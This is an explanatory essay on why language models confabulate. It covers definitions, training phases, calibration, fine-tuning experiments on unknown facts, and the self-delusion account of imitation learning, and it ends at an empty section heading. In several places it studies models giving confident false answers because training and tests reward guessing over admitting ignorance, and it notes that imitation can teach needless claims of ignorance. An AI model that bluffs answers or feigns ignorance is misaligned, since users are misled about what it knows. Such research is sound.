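# Why language models confabulate, and whether training on text is to blame

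## What confabulation is and how language models are trained

Large language models are computer programs that write text by choosing likely words one after another, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on them. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is false and written in the same fluent, confident prose as the rest. Most researchers call this error hallucination, and some call it confabulation. Researchers also disagree about its cause.

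Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, illustrate confabulation with the first author's birthday. In May 2025 they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three models for the title of his doctoral dissertation. All three invented a title, and they dated the dissertation to 2002, 2005 and 2007 and placed it at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and MIT. The correct year is 2001. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots the abbreviation PGGB. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund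 whose initials do not match.

A confabulation is a specific, fluent statement that is false or unsupported and carries no sign of doubt. "Sometime in autumn" would not have been a confabulation in answer to the birthday question, because it is vague. Neither would "perhaps 15 June, but I am not sure", because it expresses doubt. The definition includes unsupported statements because a guess can be right by chance. A date picked at random is right about once in 365 tries, but it is still a guess, produced in the same way as the wrong ones.

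Theorists sometimes judge statements only by whether they have support, regardless of whether they are true. *Innovation* (2026), a paper in learning theory, describes a framework that Kalai and the computer scientist Santosh Vempala introduced in 2024, in which a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia errs whenever it writes a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one. The definition is convenient for proofs but too harsh for ordinary use, since it would count a correct sum as an error if nobody had written it down.

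### Errors that resemble confabulation

A liar believes one thing and says another. A model could do something comparable if its internal workings favoured the right answer but training had rewarded a different one. There is no sign of this in the birthday replies. The model gave three unrelated dates, as one would expect if it had stored no date.

Repeating a falsehood from the training data is a different failure from confabulation. Large text collections contain conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and a model that reproduces one has correctly learned material that was wrong.

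A model can also contradict a document that the user has supplied. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in which a news article reports that a company's revenue was $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but the summary says the company "exceeded analyst expectations". The summary is wrong even though the article contained the right information. Many writers count this as the same error. NIST, the US government's standards agency, uses "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for any confidently presented false content, and includes output that departs from the user's input or contradicts the model's earlier statements. That definition is too broad for an inquiry into causes, because a missing fact and a misread document probably need different explanations.

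Reasoning mistakes are the last type of error that resembles confabulation but is distinct from it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model didn't lack any fact about the world. Part of the difficulty is that it receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words (here D, EEP, SEE and K), rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled out the word and got the correct answer, 1.

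*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines "confabulation" more narrowly, as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts off the program's random choices). For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. This restriction suits the paper's purpose because a detector can measure variation between repeated answers. It works less well as a definition, because it covers the miscounted Ds, which also varied, and leaves out an invented date that a model may repeat every time.

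### Two words and a proposed definition

The term "hallucination" came to language models from research on images. Computer vision researchers once used it in a positive sense, for software filling in plausible detail when it sharpens a blurred face. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, traces the negative sense to image generators that produced distorted or wholly invented objects. According to Liu and colleagues, machine translation researchers then applied the word to translations unrelated to the source sentence, and summarization researchers applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Once models were answering questions without a source document, their answers were compared with facts about the world instead. The word is now used broadly. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in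 LLMs*, use it for content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory or fabricated.

In a person, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, so the term poorly describes a language model giving a wrong birthday. A closer match is the psychiatric term confabulation. Some patients with damaged memories, when asked about an event they cannot recall, supply a plausible story and believe it. People who prefer this word for language models argue that the behaviour is the same, and they expect the comparison with human cases to be informative. They also think training encourages the behaviour, because in the texts from which a model learns, a phrase that calls for a fact is usually followed by the actual fact, which makes a plausible fact a more likely continuation than "I don't know".

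NIST reports that some commenters object to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human characteristics to software. The same objection applies to "confabulation", which is also something people do, but that word has the advantage of implying neither perception nor a wish to mislead. Liu and colleagues think it unrealistic to replace "hallucination" at this stage, and they are surely right about general usage.

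Their own proposal, which they first circulated in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, keeps the old word and defines it as inaccurate modelling of the world that shows in the output. Anyone who wants to apply the definition must first specify a reference world $W$, which fixes what is true (a source document, a database, the state of a chess game). They must also specify which part of that world the model can see, and a conflict policy $P$, which settles which source wins when two disagree. One then splits the output $y$ into its separate claims $C(y)$ and marks each claim true, false or unknown. Given an input $x$, the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

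$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : \; T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

where $T_{W,P}$ is the function that assigns the marks. Their example is a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher in summarization would mark this as an error, because it contradicts the passage. A researcher who tests general knowledge would mark it as correct. Once both have to declare $W$ and $P$, nothing is left to argue about.

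That helps anyone comparing tests, but it is less useful for studying causes, for two reasons. First, in another of their examples, a model states that the fictional country of Freedonia has two million people. The claim is marked "unknown", so it does not count as a hallucination, although it is specific, fluent and unsupported. Second, Liu and colleagues want to exclude "incentive errors", in which a model has usable signs of its own uncertainty but training has pushed it towards confident answers anyway. The formula cannot exclude these errors because it checks only whether claims are false, and a bluffed birthday is as false as one that comes from a faulty picture of the world. Researchers disagree about whether confabulations are mostly bluffs or mostly the result of faulty pictures, so a definition based on symptoms is a safer starting point.

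### Pretraining and the base model

Developers train a model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model works through a very large collection of text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The program then nudges the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers the penalty. Averaged over the text, the quantity it reduces is the cross-entropy loss

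$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's approximation to it. OpenAI, in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), stresses that no label in this process marks a statement as true or false. The model meets only examples of fluent language.

Suppose now that the model must continue the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", and that the date appeared nowhere in its training text. Its best option is to spread its probability evenly over the calendar, roughly 1/365 for each day, for an expected penalty of about 5.9. Putting nearly all the probability on one date would give a much higher penalty on average. The even spread accurately reflects the missing information. The error appears when the model generates text, because it must draw one date from the spread. It might write "15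 June", in exactly the form it would use for a date that appeared a thousand times in training, so the reader cannot tell that the other dates were just as likely.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

### Post-training

Post-training covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate good replies to sample requests. People write or select these replies, and the training uses the same next-token loss as before. The model learns to respond like an assistant, and to answer or decline requests as the sample replies do.

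The next stage trains the model on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict these choices and scores the language model's replies, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to raise that score. A variant called direct preference optimization skips the second model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Kalai and colleagues credit such methods with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in model output. But the score measures what people prefer, and a rater who cannot check a date may well prefer the reply that contains one.

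Reward from checkable results doesn't rely on a rater's opinion. The model attempts a mathematics problem with a known answer, or writes a program that has to pass a set of tests, and the reward depends on whether the result is right. This works only where an automatic check exists, as it does for much of mathematics and programming but not for most of biography.

The two-phase description still holds for recent models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, about the company's September 2026 flagship, lists improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of outputs during reinforcement learning.

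### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives each of 50 answers a probability of 80%, about 40 of them should be correct; if only 25 are, it is overconfident. Pretraining pushes towards calibration. A base model that consistently gave too much probability to some class of statements could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities down, and training tends to find such easy improvements. Kalai and colleagues reprint calibration measurements for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. Its probabilities matched its success rate well before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

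Calibration does not prevent confabulation. Suppose a model must name the birthdays of 1,000 people, and none of those birthdays were in its training data. If it gives each date a probability of 1/365, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but it will get about three birthdays right and 997 wrong.

Abstaining, which means answering "I don't know" or declining to give a specific answer, would prevent the 997 errors. A program that always abstains never confabulates, but nobody would use it. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly better program that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and abstains on everything else. It shows that a program can, in principle, avoid confabulating if it answers fewer questions. Models differ greatly in how often they abstain. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained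 on 52% of questions and answered 26% wrongly, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and answered 75% wrongly. The two models answered nearly the same share correctly, 22% and 24% respectively.

### How far current models learn from text alone

Text-only training uses written text, without images, sound or the results of the model's own actions. Critics hold that it lacks grounding, a connection between words and what they stand for that does not depend only on other words. It also lacks feedback, information about the results of the model's own output.

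By this definition GPT-6 Astra is not a text-only model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* describes a corpus for a model that outputs text but has "multimodal understanding capabilities", and lists written materials, text-bearing images and audiovisual content. The corpus may be closer to text-only than the list suggests, because a text-bearing image, such as a scanned page, is partly text. Reinforcement learning also goes beyond training on text, since the grade a model receives is information about its own output. OpenAI's summary doesn't cover how Anthropic, Google or xAI assemble their data. But any model that has had reward-based post-training has received some feedback, so the phrase "trained only on text" fits a base model better than a finished assistant.

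If language models confabulate because they lack images or feedback, then adding these should reduce confabulation, other things being equal. The statistical argument of Kalai and colleagues gives less reason to expect an improvement, because it applies to a model fitted to any distribution, with or without images. For example, a photograph of a stranger would not show a model the stranger's birthday.

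Five explanations are in play, and several of them could be true together.

- The hidden-context view blames what writers knew or perceived but did not put into the text, so that a model learns to produce specific statements without whatever had entitled the writers to make them.
- On the missing-feedback view, a model that never learns the results of its own output falls into self-delusion, the error of treating its own words as evidence about the world.
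- The rare-facts view points to singleton facts, which appear exactly once in the training data and follow no pattern from which a model could work them out.
- According to the rewarded-guessing view, training and tests give credit for a lucky answer and none for "I don't know", so models that guess come out ahead.
- The misjudged-knowledge view holds that models carry usable internal signals of what they have and have not learned, and that confabulation occurs when those signals misfire or fail to govern the answer.

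## The view that text leaves out what its writers knew

Someone who writes "our meeting is at 10" has usually checked a diary first. The sentence gives the time but doesn't mention the diary, so a program trained on many such sentences can learn to state times without learning to check them. On the hidden-context view, much confabulation arises this way. The view builds on an older idea from philosophy and sociology, that people know a great deal they never put into words.

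### What people leave unwritten

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Cyclists, for instance, keep their balance without being able to state a rule for it. The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unsaid. Somatic knowledge lies in the trained body, like the cyclist's balance. Collective knowledge, such as a sense of how to ride in traffic, comes only from living in a society. Relational knowledge could be written down, but people don't do so because they keep it secret, assume the reader already has it, or never notice that anyone might need it.

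Relational knowledge has the most to do with confabulation. A model without a body may well give poor advice about balancing on a bicycle, but getting a birthday wrong is a different kind of failure, because the people who knew the date could easily have written it down but had no reason to.

In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs draw on the philosophy of language to argue that the statistics of a text collection capture only part of meaning. They accept that the statistics capture some of it, since words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar surroundings. But they think writing is only one part of how people use language, and a text collection lacks the situations in which people used the words. Readers seldom notice the loss because they fill in the missing context themselves. Durt and colleagues compare a model's output to a collage of common phrases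 and patterns. Some new arrangements are true and others are false, and the false ones sound plausible because their pieces are familiar. This describes the invented dissertation titles well, but it doesn't explain why the models gave a title at all instead of saying "I don't know", which is also a common phrase.

In 2013 the computer scientists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described a related problem called reporting bias, which is that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. For example, "murdered" appears more often than "blinked" in large text collections, even though people blink all day and murders are rare. Reporting bias should make a model unreliable about ordinary things that people rarely mention, and researchers have tested this with the colours of everyday objects. It is less useful for explaining errors about birthdays, which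 people do write down.

Reporting bias does matter for birthdays in another way, because people seldom report what they don't know. Someone who doesn't know when Adam Kalai was born doesn't publish a page saying so, which is why "I don't know" seldom appears in training text where a date would go.

### Copying someone who has seen more

Behaviour cloning means training a program to reproduce what a demonstrator did. Pretraining is behaviour cloning on a very large scale, with everyone who wrote the text as a demonstrator. The method has a weakness that follows from one line of algebra.

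Let $h$ be the writer's hidden context, such as a diary entry, and let $x$ be the text that the writer then produced. The writer's behaviour is $P(x \mid h)$, the probability of each text given that context. The training data contain $x$ but not $h$. A model that fits the data perfectly therefore learns the average over all the contexts that writers were in:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $P(h)$ is the share of writers who were in context $h$. All of these probabilities also depend on the preceding text, which is available to both the writer and the model.

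The right-hand side can be read as picking a context at random, in proportion to how common it is, and then writing exactly as a person who had observed that context would. Whatever its internal workings, a model that samples from $P(x)$ produces the same mix of texts as a writer who follows these two steps, treating a randomly chosen context as something they had observed.

Suppose that 100 office workers each look in their diary and send a message beginning "Our meeting tomorrow is at". For 50 of them the meeting is at 10, for 30 it is at 2, and for 20 it is at 4. None of them adds "I think", because none of them has any doubt. A model that fits these messages gives the three times probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gives no probability to any expression of doubt. Now a user asks the model to write such a message without showing it the diary. If the user's meetings follow the same pattern,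 a time sampled by the model is right with probability

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

The message is wrong 62% of the time, but it is stated as flatly as the office workers' messages, which were always right. Always picking the most likely time would raise accuracy to 50% but wouldn't change the wording.

As with the unknown birthdays, the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the recipient sees only a plain statement of the time. Its tone implies near certainty because the model copied that tone from people who were certain.

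Training would also remove any doubt the model expressed. Suppose the model moved a fifth of its probability to "let me check and get back to you". Each of the three times would then have 0.8 of its former probability, and the average loss on the workers' messages would rise from about 1.03 to about 1.25. Since no worker in the data ever wrote that reply, further training would push the model back to plain statements.

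Adding some cautious writers doesn't solve the problem. If ten more workers had left their diaries at home and replied that they would have to check, the model would give that reply about 9% of the time (10 cases out of 110). That matches how often the workers lacked the information, but the model lacks it every time. Nothing in the visible text separates the workers with diaries from those without, so the model gives the reply at random.

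The demonstrator can also know less than the model, in which case imitation teaches the model to ask needless questions or claim ignorance of things it has learned. The mismatch can be in skill as well as knowledge. A person who is quick at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, so a model that copies this habit but is worse at arithmetic will use one too rarely.

A larger model knows more, so the gap narrows, but wherever a gap remains the training objective still favours the informed writer's tone. Users could close it by supplying every relevant detail, although in practice they forget some, and nothing in the output warns them when they do. (An invented time can do further damage through self-delusion, once the model continues from it.)

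### Teaching answers that the model does not have

Pretraining is a poor place to test this argument, because nobody recorded what each writer knew. Fine-tuning, the further training of a base model on a smaller set of examples, allows a cleaner test. The people who write the example answers may know things the model doesn't, but researchers can quiz the base model to find out which answers it already has before they choose which ones to train it on.

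John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the development of ChatGPT, applied the idea to fine-tuning in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (covered in Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as teaching the model how to use it. If a training question is about the genre of *Star Wars* and the web already links the film to science fiction, the model learns to output a fact it contains. If the question is about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film and the web lacks the answer, *Solo*, the model learns to give an answer whether or not it has one. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's replies, because the small model contains fewer of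 the facts behind them.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argued that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may memorize that question and answer, which he considered harmless but not very useful. If it instead generalizes from the example, as developers hope it will, it learns to make things up. Goldberg added that developers can't keep such examples out because they don't know what the model knows.

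One reader of the essay objected that if fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's parameters, the model can absorb the new fact just as it would in pretraining. Another cited OpenAI's own figures for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, in which the versions trained by imitation hallucinated less than the base models.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the claim in a controlled experiment. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out which questions the model could already answer, they asked it each one with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its top answer and 16 more sampled at random. They labelled a fact unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then built training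 sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, trained the model on each, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. With 50 passes it learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions fell. A linear formula fitted the results closely:

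$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and the two counts are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned to answer correctly. The opposite signs suggest how the InstructGPT figures could fit with Schulman's argument. Imitation helps when the answers draw on what the model already knows and hurts when they don't, so the overall effect depends on the mix of the two kinds of answers.

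The worst results came from a training set made up entirely of unknown facts, where accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% by the end of training. On questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Performance worsened even on types of question that never appeared in training, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at answering who founded something. Gekhman and colleagues took this spread as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of answering without knowledge.

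They also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a training set where half of the facts were unknown. Trained on the original answers, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. Trained with the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all test questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does, but changing only the labels greatly reduced confabulation.

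Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, came closer to testing the hidden-context argument. They reasoned that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but it can lower its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. They called the result an intelligent "blind guess". This is the same average as in the diary example, but based on how often each answer occurs instead of each meeting time.

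To check this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four options. In the other, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models gave sensible answers to familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set moved towards equal probabilities for all four options, and the other moved towards half B and half C. So when a model didn't know the answer, the mix of answers to the unfamiliar training questions determined its guess.

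Kang and colleagues found the practical consequence in longer texts when they trained the model to write biographies and plot summaries, using human-written examples whose writers presumably knew their subjects. Only 47% of the facts in the model's biographies and 45% of those in its plot summaries were true. As the subjects became more obscure, accuracy fell but the amount of detail stayed about the same. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the model described a furry yellow dog and the boy who owned him.

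### Forgetting or a habit of invention

More recent work has weakened Gekhman and colleagues' interpretation of their own results. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) begins by reproducing the effect in newer models from the Qwen and Llama families. In the main experiment, accuracy on facts the base model had known peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy held steady when the unknown facts were left out of the training set.

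Learning new facts may damage old ones because the model acquires a habit of invention, as Schulman's argument implies, or because the new facts overwrite similar old ones. The content of the new facts should make little difference in the first case, so long as the model doesn't know them, but should matter a good deal in the second. To tell these explanations apart, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places and the countries they were supposedly in. Some of the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes for names. The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 percentage points when the invented places had realistic names, and by 0 to 4 points when they had codes.

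With 10,000 new facts, the loss was 2.1 points for codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of half-realistic names, and 10.3 for realistic names. The loss was larger when the base model's internal representations of the new names were more similar to those of real cities. On this account, the model stores Bergadena close to Milan, so a change that links Bergadena to Greece also pulls Milan towards Greece.

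A remedy they tested supports the same conclusion. Self-distillation adds a training penalty whenever the model's output probabilities drift from those of an earlier, frozen copy of itself. With this penalty, the model learned the unknown facts almost as well as before, but the loss of old ones shrank from about 15 points to about 2. If a habit of invention had caused the loss, training on so many unknown answers should still have produced a similar loss.

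This is good evidence that most of the lost accuracy was forgetting. The damage came from memorizing the new answers, which Goldberg had considered harmless. But Kaplan and colleagues counted an error only when the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. They did not measure how often it invents answers to questions it could never answer, which is the main subject of Schulman's argument. They also did not test the guessing pattern that Kang and colleagues found, and interference between similar names doesn't obviously explain why a model would settle on half B and half C. Their invented-places test covered only one relation, from places to countries, so it doesn't establish why Gekhman and colleagues saw damage spread to unrelated types of question.

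The size of the effect in ordinary assistant training is also uncertain. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it had started. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites Ghosal and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on widely known facts tended to be more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. Some developers have acted on such findings. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta kept the examples it used to fine-tune its Llama 3 models in line with what the models had learned in pretraining.

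### What a good predictor can infer

Critics can reply that the diary example gives the model too little information. In real text the hidden context leaves traces, and a model that predicts well must use them. If an earlier message places the meeting after lunch, that rules out 10 o'clock, and the probabilities become 0.6 for 2 o'clock and 0.4 for 4 o'clock. A sampled time is then right 52% of the time instead of 38%. An earlier message that gives the time removes the problem. This is a fair point, and it suggests that confabulation should be rarer where the surrounding text gives more information. But better inference changes only how often the guess is right. As long as any uncertainty remains, the model still writes its guess in a tone of certainty.

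Critics can also point out that people often admit ignorance in writing. Forum posts are full of "not sure, but", and scientists report margins of error. A model certainly learns these phrases and something about when people use them. Imitation works when nobody knows the answer, as with next week's lottery numbers, because the writers were as ignorant as the model. It causes trouble when informed people can easily answer a question and the model can't, because those writers had no reason to express doubt. If the hidden-context view is correct, models should confabulate more about a stranger's birthday than about next week's lottery numbers.

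Kang and colleagues trained three versions of a model on trivia questions. The first was trained to give the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave the same reply to unfamiliar questions it had not seen in training. The third was trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies, but these were assigned regardless of what the model knew. It gave that reply about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

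That last version has the same problem as the model that learned from ten workers without diaries. It had plenty of admissions of ignorance to copy, but they didn't match the gaps in its own knowledge. Ordinary text has the same defect, since no writer's knowledge ends exactly where the model's does. The version with matched labels shows that the defect can be fixed, at least for short questions, and that the model must have had some usable signal of which questions were unfamiliar. So the hidden-context argument explains how a model behaves by default after imitating informed people, but it doesn't show that a model trained on text must keep behaving that way.

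### The same gap in video

The derivation doesn't require $x$ to be text. It applies whenever a model imitates someone who is better informed than it is. For example, $x$ could be office video. In one clip, a woman glances at her phone and tells a colleague that the meeting is at 10, but the camera doesn't show the screen. A model that learns to predict such videos will produce people who glance at phones and announce times, and those times will be guesses, just as before.

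Training on video would still narrow some gaps. A camera records blinking whether or not anyone thinks it worth mentioning, so the usual reporting bias should be weaker, and a film of a cyclist contains information about balance that no manual does. But video doesn't record what people remember or what they looked up before filming began, which includes most birthdays and dissertation titles. The case for blaming text in particular is therefore strongest for ordinary facts that nobody writes down, and much weaker for the names and dates in the best-known examples of confabulation.

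The remedies don't depend on the medium either. A user can paste the diary into the request so that the model doesn't have to guess the hidden context. Developers can match the training answers to what the model knows, or reward right answers and penalize wrong ones, although how well rewards restore calibration in practice is a separate question. Kang and colleagues got their model to decline unfamiliar trivia questions by changing some of the written answers it learned from, without adding images, sound or action.

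## The view that a model without feedback takes its own words as evidence

A model that invents a meeting time usually goes on writing. After "Our meeting tomorrow is at 10", it may add that the user should leave home by 9:15 and cancel a 9:30 call. The office workers could safely add such details because they had checked their diaries, but the model guessed the time and continues as if it had checked.

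In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind call this error self-delusion and work out when it arises. They consider any program that learns to act by imitating an expert, such as a driver or a person guiding a robot arm. A language model is such a program, and its actions are words.

### The prize and the frog

Their main example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from many rounds of this game, but its data leave out what the expert knew. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize, $a$ the box that the expert opens, and $o$ the outcome, which is $+1$ for the prize and $-1$ for the frog.

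Before the expert moves, the model gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, the model can infer that the prize is there, because the expert never opens the wrong box. So $P(\theta \mid a)$, the probability that the prize is in box $\theta$ given the expert's choice, is 1 for the opened box and 0 for the other. The predicted chance of a prize is then

$$P(o=+1 \mid a) = \sum_\theta P(o=+1 \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta \mid a) = 1\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 0 = 1$$

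This is correct as long as the expert does the choosing. Suppose instead that the model plays the game itself, still with no information about where the prize is. It imitates the expert by drawing from its own predictions, in effect tossing a coin, and opens box 1. If it then puts its own choice into the same formula, it predicts with probability 1 that the prize is in box 1. Had it opened box 2, it would have predicted the same for that box. But a coin toss carries no information about the prize, so the correct probability is still 1/2.

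The formula went wrong because seeing something happen and making it happen justify different conclusions. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain the difference with a farmer's lawn sprinkler. The farmer uses it more in some seasons than in others, so someone who sees how long it runs learns something about the time of year, but someone who switches it on learns nothing about the season by doing so. Statisticians call the first case conditioning on a variable and the second intervening on it, which they write with the do-operator, $\text{do}(a)$.

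The model's choice of box was an intervention, so it should leave the probabilities for the prize where they were, at $P(\theta) = 1/2$ for each box:

$$P(o=+1 \mid \text{do}(a)) = \sum_\theta P(o=+1 \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = 1\cdot \tfrac12 + 0\cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

The two calculations differ only in that one uses $P(\theta)$ where the other uses $P(\theta \mid a)$. Neither affects which box the model opens. The model opens each box half the time and finds the frog just as often whether or not it later falls into self-delusion.

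### Cheeseburgers and slot machines

Ortega and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined conversation. A customer asks a fast-food chatbot what is on the menu, and it answers cheeseburgers. The customer replies that the menu is tacos, and the chatbot agrees. When the customer asks again, the chatbot goes back to cheeseburgers, and the exchange repeats.

Here the hidden context is the menu, $m$. People who state what is on a menu have usually read it, so in training text the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" is good evidence that they are. Let $q$ be the customer's question, $r$ the chatbot's reply and $c$ the correction. A model that makes no distinction between its own words and other people's in effect weighs the possible menus like this:

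$$P(m \mid q, r, c) \propto P(m)\,P(q \mid m)\,P(r \mid m, q)\,P(c \mid m, q, r)$$

Including the factor $P(r \mid m, q)$ means treating the chatbot's reply as testimony from someone who had read the menu. If we treat the reply as an intervention instead, that factor drops out, and the invented cheeseburgers don't count as evidence against the customer's correction.

The conversation illustrates this view only loosely, though. The chatbot has also said tacos once before it returns to cheeseburgers, and by the same reasoning that reply should count as evidence for tacos. The two replies roughly cancel, so something else must explain the return to cheeseburgers, such as a strong prior expectation that fast-food restaurants sell them.

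A simulation in the same paper demonstrates this better. It has five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that each pay out 25% of the time. An imperfect expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Two programs imitate this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which machine is best. One conditions on its own past choices, and the other treats them as interventions.

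Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each program. The program that conditioned on its choices settled on the best machine in only one run. In another, it played the same bad machine 19 times out of 20, although it won only five times in that run. The program that treated its choices as interventions found the best machine in all three runs. Across the last five rounds of each run, it played that machine 14 times out of 15.

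The first program kept playing the same machine after losses because it counted its own choices as the expert's. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. That happens 25% of the time if machine 3 is the best one and 75% of the time if it isn't, so the loss should cut the odds on machine 3, relative to any other machine, to a third. But the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one, so counting the choice as the expert's multiplies the odds by six. Together, the two updates double the odds. Although the program receives feedback in every round, each loss on machine 3 raises the probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best.

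### When the problem disappears

Self-delusion occurs only when the context is hidden from the model. If the model learns where the prize is before it chooses, its choice gives it no further information about the location, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same prediction. Similarly, a chatbot doesn't need to infer a menu from its own replies if the menu has been pasted into the conversation. The context doesn't have to be stated explicitly, since other observations may be detailed enough to identify it.

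The size of the error depends on how much outside information the model has. Ortega and colleagues expect it to be negligible in many areas where observations are informative, and large where observations are ambiguous and the model can't gather more of them. So self-delusion should do the most harm on obscure subjects, where the first guess is also most likely to be wrong.

A larger model or more of the same text would not help. Even a perfect predictor of the expert's behaviour would have the problem, because every recorded choice came from someone who knew the hidden context. Ortega and colleagues propose a different kind of training, in which the model acts and an expert who can see the hidden context then reveals what they would have done at that point. The penalty depends on the probability the model gave the expert's action, not on what the model did. Over many rounds, the model learns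 that its own past choices are not evidence about the hidden context.

This method needs an expert available throughout training. A fixed set of recordings isn't enough, because once the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and that is how pretraining on text works. Chat transcripts mark which turns belong to the assistant, so a model could in principle learn to give those turns less weight. But when people who know the answers write the sample replies, imitation training doesn't teach it to do so.

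### Training a model on its own failures

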